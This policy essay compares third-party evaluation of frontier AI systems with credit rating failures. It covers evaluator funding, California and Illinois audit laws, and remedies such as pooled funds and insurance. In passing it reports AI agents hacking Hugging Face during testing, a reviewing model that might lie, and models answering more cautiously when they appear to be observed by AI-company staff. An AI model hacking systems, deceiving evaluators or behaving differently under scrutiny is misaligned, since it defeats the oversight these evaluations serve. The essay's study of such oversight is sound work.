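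In *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam studied how market prices responded to rating changes. They found that ratings became more informative after Dodd-Frank, except for highly complex assets, which are the hardest for investors to judge for themselves. This disagrees with the finding that ratings became less useful. The results fit models in which issuers shop for ratings and agencies decide how much information to provide.

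## Who chooses and pays the outside evaluators of AI systems

Most bond issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate them. Developers of the most advanced AI systems also have a large say in who evaluates their systems, but they don't always pay for the evaluations. Some evaluators charge the developer, some rely on donations, and some are government bodies.

A third-party AI evaluator is an organization outside the developer that tests an AI system or audits the developer's safety practices. Unlike the credit rating agencies, these evaluators have no shared scale. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American policy group, describes how hard it is to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. It also finds little agreement about which risks matter most.

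### Evaluators funded by donors

METR is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Most of its income comes from donations. Its supporters include foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, which oversees the most capable models for the European Commission.

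METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. In an earlier fundraising post, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and their donations made up less than half of its funding. She gave this as an example of METR's conflicting incentives, and added that high pay at AI companies made it harder for METR to recruit.

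The companies do give METR access to their models and many free tokens, the units of text by which developers measure and charge for model use. METR uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress and tests AI systems, also relies mainly on donors. According to Epoch AI's *Our funding*, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving gave it $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026.

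### What developers can withhold from a report

METR relies on donations, so it doesn't need to charge developers, but it still needs their permission to examine unreleased models. In early 2026 it assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sets out the terms of this assessment in unusual detail.

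Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, agreed with that company on what private information could be made public, and then wrote a public report on all four.

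The companies had no right to approve the public report. This was an improvement for METR, because some earlier agreements had required it to submit evaluation reports for approval. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response.

Companies could also leave the exercise at any point before approving the use of their private information, and METR would not reveal that they had left. They could redact private information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

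METR acknowledges that needing good relationships with the companies influenced the result. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions but says the pilot was not designed to hold companies firmly to account.

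### An inquiry that ran on free credits

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, work on its premises to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that METR took no payment from OpenAI. METR did accept free credits for OpenAI's models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth.

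That is close to the roughly $500,000 that S&P usually charged to rate an average CDO. Unlike a fee, the credits were used up in the inquiry, and METR could not keep them as income. But it could hardly have done the work without them. The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' activity, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on AI to read most of the material. METR says that a similar inquiry would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without such help.

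OpenAI also supplied the model that did the reading. Stan (2026) points out in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that it came from the same family as the models that took part in the attack. METR did not notice the model lying in its analysis but could not rule it out. During the inquiry, OpenAI raised the limit on METR's use of the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

OpenAI also controlled the scope of the inquiry. It set the dates METR could examine and excluded its own investigation and its plans for preventing another incident. At first METR received only a selection of about 285 records. After METR noted in its draft reports that the data might be incomplete, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them a much larger set. METR then traced a random sample of 100 messages between agents and estimated that its records included the agents behind well over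 95% of the relevant messages.

OpenAI could redact any private information from the published version, but METR was free to describe the general terms of the inquiry. METR's confidential report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 of them in the public report, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

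OpenAI also commented on the draft, and in response METR made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone. METR writes that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected its judgment calls in drafting and editing. It stands by its findings and credits OpenAI with answering questions openly and sharing more data when asked.

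### Evaluators that charge developers

Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for developers and others, generally asks to be paid the market rate. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it describes this as fair compensation, and as suitable until the field develops other ways to fund the work.

Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the outcome of an evaluation. It also refuses grants and investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and keeps staff with a financial interest in such an organization off the project. Its stated aims include preventing a "race to the bottom" in the quality of evaluations. Its reports are not automatically public. Every new project starts at the highest level of secrecy, and staff have to justify sharing more.

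Accounting and cybersecurity firms are entering the same business. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, sells audits of companies' AI controls. In *Schellman CEO*, the firm's chief executive, Desai (2026), describes a new joint service from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, a certification company. The service combines a standard examination of a company's security controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter.

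### Government evaluators

In the United States, the main government evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency, NIST. On May 5, 2026, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test their models before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers may give CAISI versions of their models with some or all safeguards removed, so that evaluators can see what the underlying model can do.

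An executive order that President Trump signed on June 2 encourages, but does not require, developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

The order also required officials to write a framework for these reviews by August 1. A White House official told the news site Semafor that they finished it on time, but the White House would not say whether it would publish it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before officials briefed them. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on September 9, AI policy advocates urged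 the president to publish the framework. Without the framework, outsiders cannot know what the government tests for or what it does with the results.

The European Union's AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate general-purpose AI models itself or appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. Stan reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026.

### California's two laws

California has gone further than the federal government in regulating private evaluators. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on September 9, 2026. SB 813 provides for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the state recognizes as expert in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets rules for their conduct. The table is based on the enacted texts in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

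| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the state's Government Operations Agency | Sets criteria for IVOs by January 1, 2028, and designates those that qualify | Opens a register by January 1, 2029, which auditors must join |
| Who chooses the evaluator | The developer, which does not have to hire one | The company being audited |
| Who may pay | The developer, at reasonable market rates | The company being audited, if the pay is reasonable |
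| What the developer gains | An audit that counts as evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide it | A report on its controls, with no state endorsement |

Under SB 813, whether and how much an IVO is paid may not depend on the result of its assessment. The IVO must also reach its conclusions free of the developer's control. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO for problems including conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records and weak cybersecurity.

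The law lets each applicant propose its own tests, measures and methods, and the agency judges the application against criteria that draw on existing standards. The working groups that advise the agency must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each IVO reports annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes in its funding that affect its independence. SB 813 does not require an IVO to publish its findings about a particular developer.

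An early version of the bill, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have made certification more valuable to developers. The state attorney general would have approved private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

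Legislators made further cuts on August 24, removing a proposed state commission on AI safety and a requirement that the state develop its own safety standards. They also made clear that no developer has to hire an IVO. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed these changes but still considered a separate California system premature.

From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who offers or carries out a "covered" audit in California to be registered. Covered audits examine the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a study of what a model can do, such as much of METR's work, might not qualify.

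A registered auditor may not have a financial or other interest that would be expected to impair its independence, but reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such an interest. The auditor may not assess systems or controls that it designed for the client. It also may not assign anyone to the audit who, in the previous 12 months, was significantly responsible for the matter under audit as an employee of the client.

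The rule on auditors taking jobs with the developers they audit became weaker as the bill progressed. An earlier version barred them from doing so for 12 months after an audit. Under the enacted law, individuals may not seek or accept such a job while they are working on the audit, but they could apply to the developer the day after finishing.

Neither law limits how much of an auditor's revenue may come from one client, as the SEC's 10% rule does for rating agencies, or how long an auditor may keep the same client. AB 1405 allows the agency to add further independence standards, and it exempts licensed accountants from its own independence rules if they follow those of their profession.

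The auditor gives its report to the company it audited, and AB 1405 does not require either of them to publish it. The report must list any matters the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in its access to evidence. The auditor must keep its records for at least ten years. Members of the public, including the auditor's own employees, can report misconduct to the agency, which can remove an auditor from the register.

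### Required audits in Illinois and plans elsewhere

California left audits optional in SB 813, but Illinois has created demand for them. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*).

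The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* adds that the act sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing audit results. Developers must also publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and update it every year. The Transparency Coalition is an advocacy group that supports audits and commented on the wording of the Illinois bill.

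A Virginia law passed in 2026 requires a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license independent AI auditors. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

Congress has not settled on an approach. A June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), has a section on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection.

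### Voluntary promises by developers

Some of the largest AI companies committed to outside scrutiny in an accord that the White House released on September 29, 2026. According to Desai, the accord calls on developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check that the controls work. An independent committee of each company's board is to oversee the findings and the response to them.

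Desai objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to do these assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai's firm would benefit from rules that favour accredited auditors, but she identifies specific omissions. An evaluator could agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for approval of the whole system.

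Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more detailed offer on September 12. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside frontier developers, partly to verify any agreement to slow the development of more capable models. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding just for being unfavourable.

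In the Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko asked specialists about the plan. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thought the right to redact defeated the purpose. He also warned that evaluators who work alongside a company's staff become their friends and find it harder to criticize them. He thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, because a million documents can be as useless to them as none.

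Working inside a company could also affect evaluators' tests. In August, the non-profit lab Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer apparent employees of AI companies more cautiously. If a model responds to embedded evaluators as it does to employees, they might see slightly safer behaviour than the public does.

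## How far the rating evidence applies to AI evaluators

Several critics of private AI evaluation cite credit ratings as a warning. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes rating shopping, in which banks took their securities from one agency to the next until they got a AAA rating. The evidence from CDOs points more to catering, because Moody's and S&P rated most deals together and almost always agreed on AAA.

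If AI developers shop among honest evaluators for the most favourable result, publishing every result would largely solve the problem, but if evaluators loosen their tests to keep clients, every published result could still be too favourable.

### Seven conditions behind the rating failures

The ratings that failed worst came from a market with seven features that made leniency profitable or hard to detect, and AI evaluation shares some of them.

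| Condition | Mortgage securities and CDOs before 2008 | AI evaluation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The client chooses the evaluator | Yes | Mostly |
| Several evaluators compete for the same work | Yes, three agencies | Little so far, but growing |
| A pass has legal or commercial value | Yes, a great deal | Some, mainly under new laws |
| Users cannot check the result | Largely true | True for unreleased models, partly true for public ones |
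| Errors show late | Yes, often after years | Sooner for common failures, but not for rare disasters |
| A few large clients supply most revenue | Yes | Few possible clients, but donors pay for much of the work |
| Unfavourable results can stay private | Yes | Often |

### Choice and competition

Developers usually decide who evaluates their unreleased models. Kalkar and colleagues point out that a developer either invites or hires an outside evaluator, and controls the terms in both cases. Even the US government's tests depend on voluntary agreements. The most relevant finding comes from Gujarat, where false reports of compliance fell by about 80% once factories no longer chose or paid their auditors, although other parts of the reform may have helped.

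AI evaluators compete for clients much less than rating agencies did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that specialized non-profits and government-backed institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research 15 to 20. Evaluators had enough work that they had to choose which systems to prioritize.

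AI evaluators also specialize, so a developer that dislikes Apollo's tests for deception cannot replace them with SecureBio's tests for biological risks. In the CDO data, when Moody's model supported a AAA tranche ten percentage points larger than S&P's model did, S&P added about seven points to the tranche. That response requires two firms to judge the same product on the same scale.

This may change as larger firms enter the market. Anthropic partnered with the consulting firm Accenture on evaluations in September 2026, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. If several firms offer similar audits to the same few developers, their position will be closer to that of Moody's and S&P.

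Even an evaluator with no competitors can feel pressure from a developer. Brundage and colleagues note that an evaluator's access to future models depends on a good relationship with the developer. The gain from leniency in the earlier inequality could therefore be continued access instead of a fee. METR has acknowledged that concern about access affected how it drafted its reports.

### The value of a pass

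In the model of Opp and colleagues, capital rules that reward high ratings can lead even a monopoly agency to sell inflated grades.

AI evaluations carry no comparable reward yet. In California, an audit will count as evidence in a lawsuit but will not decide the outcome, and a Connecticut pilot programme offers similar help in court to companies whose systems pass verification. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems, and they expect insurers to offer better terms to businesses that use audited models. Such rewards would encourage more audits, but they would also increase what a developer could gain from a lenient one. A duty to undergo an audit gives developers less reason to seek a lenient one than a reward for passing does.

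### Checking results and finding errors

Buyers of mortgage securities generally could not see information on individual loans, but outsiders can test an AI model once it is public, and so check both the developer and its evaluators. Xia's study suggests that such checks can help, since S&P's ratings followed companies' default risk more closely after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began covering those companies.

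Outsiders cannot repeat tests of unreleased models or inspect a developer's internal safeguards, and published reports often leave out information that readers need to judge the evaluation. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports did not describe the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest or how much access they had to the model.

Mistakes in ratings could take years to appear. When an evaluator misses a weakness in a public model, the model's many users may find it much sooner. A second team can also rerun many AI tests within weeks, much as Gujarat's engineers repeated the auditors' pollution readings. These faster checks make it easier to reward accurate evaluators than accurate rating agencies.

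A year without a rare catastrophe is weak evidence about whether an evaluator judged the risk correctly. Brundage and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower limit on how badly a model might behave. A second team using the same tests would repeat any error built into them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute considers the science too new for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe.

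Developers also replace their models quickly, so an evaluation can be out of date before anyone finds a mistake in it. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between releases at leading companies.

### Large clients and unpublished findings

In mortgage ratings, investors demanded higher yields on large issuers' AAA tranches, which suggests that client power affected the grades. Frontier AI evaluators have even fewer potential clients. According to Brundage and colleagues, auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to their independence when it supplies more than 10% or 15% of their fees. An auditor that worked only for five developers of equal size would get 20% of its revenue from each. To reduce each share to 10%, it would have to earn half its revenue elsewhere.

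Donations have kept many evaluators from depending on fees, but donors can also create conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many evaluators are closely tied to the AI industry and to charities in effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work. For example, the chief executive of the evaluator Guidelight used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. These ties are a reason for disclosure, but they do not show that anyone changed a finding. The rating studies are little help here because Moody's, S&P and Fitch did not depend on donations.

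The rating evidence is more useful for understanding unpublished findings. Sangiorgi and Spatt's model shows how issuers can mislead investors who do not know which agencies the issuers have contacted. AI developers can often keep an evaluation private, and Brundage and colleagues report that some do not name the evaluators they have used.

A developer can benefit from selective publication even if evaluators don't use a grading scale. Suppose a model has a serious flaw that any competent evaluator has a 70% chance of finding. If the developer hires one evaluator, there is a 30% chance that the evaluator will miss the flaw. If it hires three who work independently, the chance that at least one will miss it rises to 66%, and the developer can publish only that report.

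### Shifting standards and harm to outsiders

Without a common scale, an evaluator cannot inflate a grade by a notch, and regulators cannot write a rule that rewards everything above BBB-. But a developer can get a favourable report by narrowing the questions the evaluator asks. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

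Clients may even help set the standard. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says she works with the client to define a good result "a hundred percent of the time". This is reasonable because a tool for drivers needs different tests from one that handles insurance claims. But S&P delayed its CDO model after a single bank objected, and an AI client that helps design the test can influence the result more directly than that bank could.

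Credit ratings and AI evaluations also differ in who suffers when the evaluator is wrong. Investors in bad bonds lost their own money or their clients', so they had some reason to question a rating. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2026) points out that much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who neither make nor use the system. A company hit by a cyberattack from someone else's AI agent, for example, had no say in which evaluator the developer hired.

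The more encouraging rating studies apply better to some AI tests than to others. S&P entered the market for insurer ratings with stricter standards than A.M. Best's because strong insurers wanted to stand out to customers who cared whether claims would be paid. Businesses that buy AI may likewise pay for strict tests of reliability, but they have less reason to pay for strict tests of harms that would fall mainly on others.

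### Licensed verifiers that compete

Gillian Hadfield's plan for "regulatory markets" would have governments license private regulators and hold them accountable for safety, while AI developers would pay the regulators to oversee them. Dean Ball has proposed a similar system, which he compares to bank supervision, and the non-profit Fathom has turned his version into model legislation. Weil, who criticizes their reasoning, summarizes it as the view that legislators understand frontier AI less well than its developers do and that the technology changes too quickly for fixed rules. On this view, private verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition should push them to improve their standards and keep them current.

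Weil replies that verifiers will compete to be lenient if developers choose and pay them. Governments could revoke the licences of lenient verifiers, but only if they had experts able to question the verifiers' technical judgments. He argues that having such experts would remove much of the reason for using private verifiers. He also objects to shielding certified developers from lawsuits, as an early version of California's SB 813 would have done. The law the state later enacted does not grant that shield.

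His argument about expertise is too strong. Checking a sample of someone's work takes fewer people than doing all of it, and in Gujarat the engineers repeated only a fifth of the readings. However, they had an agreed method of measurement and a legal limit to compare the results with, and a government that checked AI verifiers would often have neither.

The history of credit ratings also shows that licensing evaluators is not enough. The SEC decided which agencies' ratings counted, but from 2007 the law barred it from regulating their methods. Hadfield's plan is stricter because governments would hold verifiers responsible for results. That could work for harms that happen often enough to measure, such as fraud or data leaks. For a catastrophe that may never happen, officials would have to judge the verifier's methods instead, which makes Weil's objection much stronger.

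Fathom acknowledges that AI evaluation has no shared rules on independence, and it wants separate bodies to accredit evaluators. Accreditation would help exclude incompetent firms, but it would not by itself stop a developer from choosing the most lenient accredited evaluator.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil, a senior fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer would assess the developer, or hire an evaluator to do so, and would pay for harm the developer caused. It would lose money on claims if it charged too little and lose the client if it charged too much.

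The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims. Policies would typically last a year and cover the whole company, with a new assessment after a major change such as a large training run. Developers whose systems were hard to evaluate would pay more, which would give them a reason to be open.

Weil cites as a precedent Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organization that began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers. Car insurers also fund an institute that tests vehicle safety. These are good examples of insurers paying for honest tests, but they deal with fires and crashes, which happen often enough for insurers to learn from their mistakes.

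The financial crisis is a less reassuring precedent. AIG was an insurer with its own capital at risk, and it lost $33.2 billion on CDOs of asset-backed securities. Banks that kept AAA tranches also had a strong reason to judge the risk correctly, but they shared the agencies' mistaken view of the housing market. Weil accepts that bearing the risk is not enough by itself, and he wants insurers to hold adequate capital and developers to share the losses.

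Insurers can also prefer lenient evaluators. US life insurers, for example, had reason to prefer lenient private ratings. An insurer would have a similar reason if regulators used AI evaluations to decide how much capital it needed.

Insurance works worst for the largest risks. Suppose a developer has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its insurer has $10 billion of capital. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. But the insurer cannot lose more than $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $10 million a year, and it has little reason to charge for the other 99% of the expected damage.

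Weil recognizes this problem. For such risks, he would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He would keep some public oversight and possibly make all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe caused by one of them. He also argues that many precautions against insurable harm, such as better security and closer monitoring of AI agents, would make catastrophes less likely. That is plausible, but managing the most extreme risks would still require the kind of public expertise that his plan is meant to do without.

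### Remedies and what supports them

The proposed remedies differ a great deal in how much evidence supports them.

| Remedy | Main support |
|---|---|
| A third party assigns evaluators | A randomized experiment that also changed pay and monitoring |
| Developers pay into a common fund | The same experiment, and similar funds in other industries |
| Insurers pay for harm | Argument and historical examples |
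| Developers disclose every engagement | Economic models and evidence of selective publication |
| Limits on revenue from one client | Indirect evidence from large mortgage issuers |
| Cooling-off periods between jobs | Argument and practice in other professions |
| The AEF-1 standard | Mostly argument |
| AI assurance levels | Argument and a few early trials |

Brundage and many co-authors, including Ball, Weil and a member of Fathom, consider the evidence too limited to recommend any payment model. They call for urgent research into alternatives to payment by the developer.

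### Assigned evaluators and pooled funds

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund that would select and pay evaluators. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution the paper estimates at roughly $10 million to $50 million. Evaluators would have to rotate after a set period with the same company. The plan is voluntary, so a developer that expected bad results could refuse to join.

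The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) has a similar weakness. It proposes a federal body to accredit auditors and assign them to audits, but companies would choose whether to pay the fee that funds the system.

Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory. Evaluators would bid for each assignment by submitting a work plan, and an independent committee would consider their competence before comparing prices. The developer could object to an evaluator only for a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating tests, and neither developers nor the original evaluators could block these repeat tests.

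That reserve could pay for repeat checks like those in Gujarat's reform. Kalkar and colleagues would use reviews of evaluators' past work to decide who gets future assignments. This should work faster than it would for bonds, at least for tests that others can repeat.

The precedents for paying evaluators from a pooled fund mainly show that the arrangement is practical. Drug companies pay fees that support the US regulator's review of their products, and public companies fund the board that oversees their auditors. Neither example proves that pooled payment makes evaluators more accurate, and the Gujarat experiment tested it only as part of a larger reform.

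### Disclosure and independence rules

A public register of every evaluation that a developer began, including any it abandoned, would directly address shopping. Selective publication would be harder to hide if outsiders knew that three evaluators had examined a model and only one had reported.

Sangiorgi and Spatt's model supports a register, as do signs that bond issuers withheld unfavourable ratings. A register would do less to prevent catering, and it could discourage voluntary evaluations. METR let companies leave its 2026 risk assessment secretly, partly because it needed their cooperation. A register would therefore work better where the law requires an audit.

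The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations founded in December 2025, has written a standard called AEF-1 for its members' work. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, says it applies the main terms by disclosing whether a developer funded an assessment, refusing any payment that depends on the result, and choosing its own methods. Developers can ask SecureBio to remove confidential information from a report, but not to hide poor performance.

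Bolton and colleagues' model supports the rule on payment. But as Brundage and colleagues point out, an evaluator may still expect to lose future work or access if it writes a harsh report.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman identifies other gaps. The AEF-1 checklist covers whether evaluators work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they recently did or are about to. He cites METR's disclosure that one evaluator in its assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there, although the checklist correctly recorded no simultaneous employment. The disclosure let readers judge the conflict, but a stricter rule would have removed the evaluator from the project.

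AEF-1 also bars control by the developer under evaluation but does not expressly bar control by its competitors. OpenAI named Goodfire as an evaluator in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. Bak-Coleman notes that the announcements do not say whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A competitor's influence could make an evaluator too harsh, and the rating studies hardly address that danger.

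Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction. They suggest that recent employees could still do narrow technical work without leading an audit, because few people have the necessary skills. They also want auditors to avoid depending heavily on one client, but accept that frontier AI may need a limit above the usual 10% or 15% of revenue. The SEC faced the same difficulty when it exempted small rating agencies from its 10% rule.

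Legal liability is another possible safeguard. Some scholars have proposed making financial gatekeepers such as rating agencies liable for failures even when they were not negligent. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, considers that approach unsuitable for AI and prefers accreditation, independence rules and disclosure of testing methods.

### AI assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which would tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit:

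| Level | Typical length | What the auditor examines | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, with some internal information | Possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer | Key systems in more depth, internal safety documents and staff interviews | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Models' internal workings and any other area of concern | Not yet feasible |
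| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The whole company, closely enough to detect deliberate deception | Not yet feasible |

The levels describe the depth of an audit, so an AAL-2 audit could conclude that a developer's safeguards are poor. Labeling audits by depth would make it harder to present a brief, narrow test as approval of a whole company. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits.

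But an assurance level could acquire some of the commercial value of a credit rating. If government buyers accepted only AAL-2 audits, developers would look for the least intrusive auditor offering that label, and auditors could compete by doing less work. Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body that could inspect audits and revoke auditors' credentials. They suggest it could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, which would show whether audits with the same label had involved the same scrutiny.
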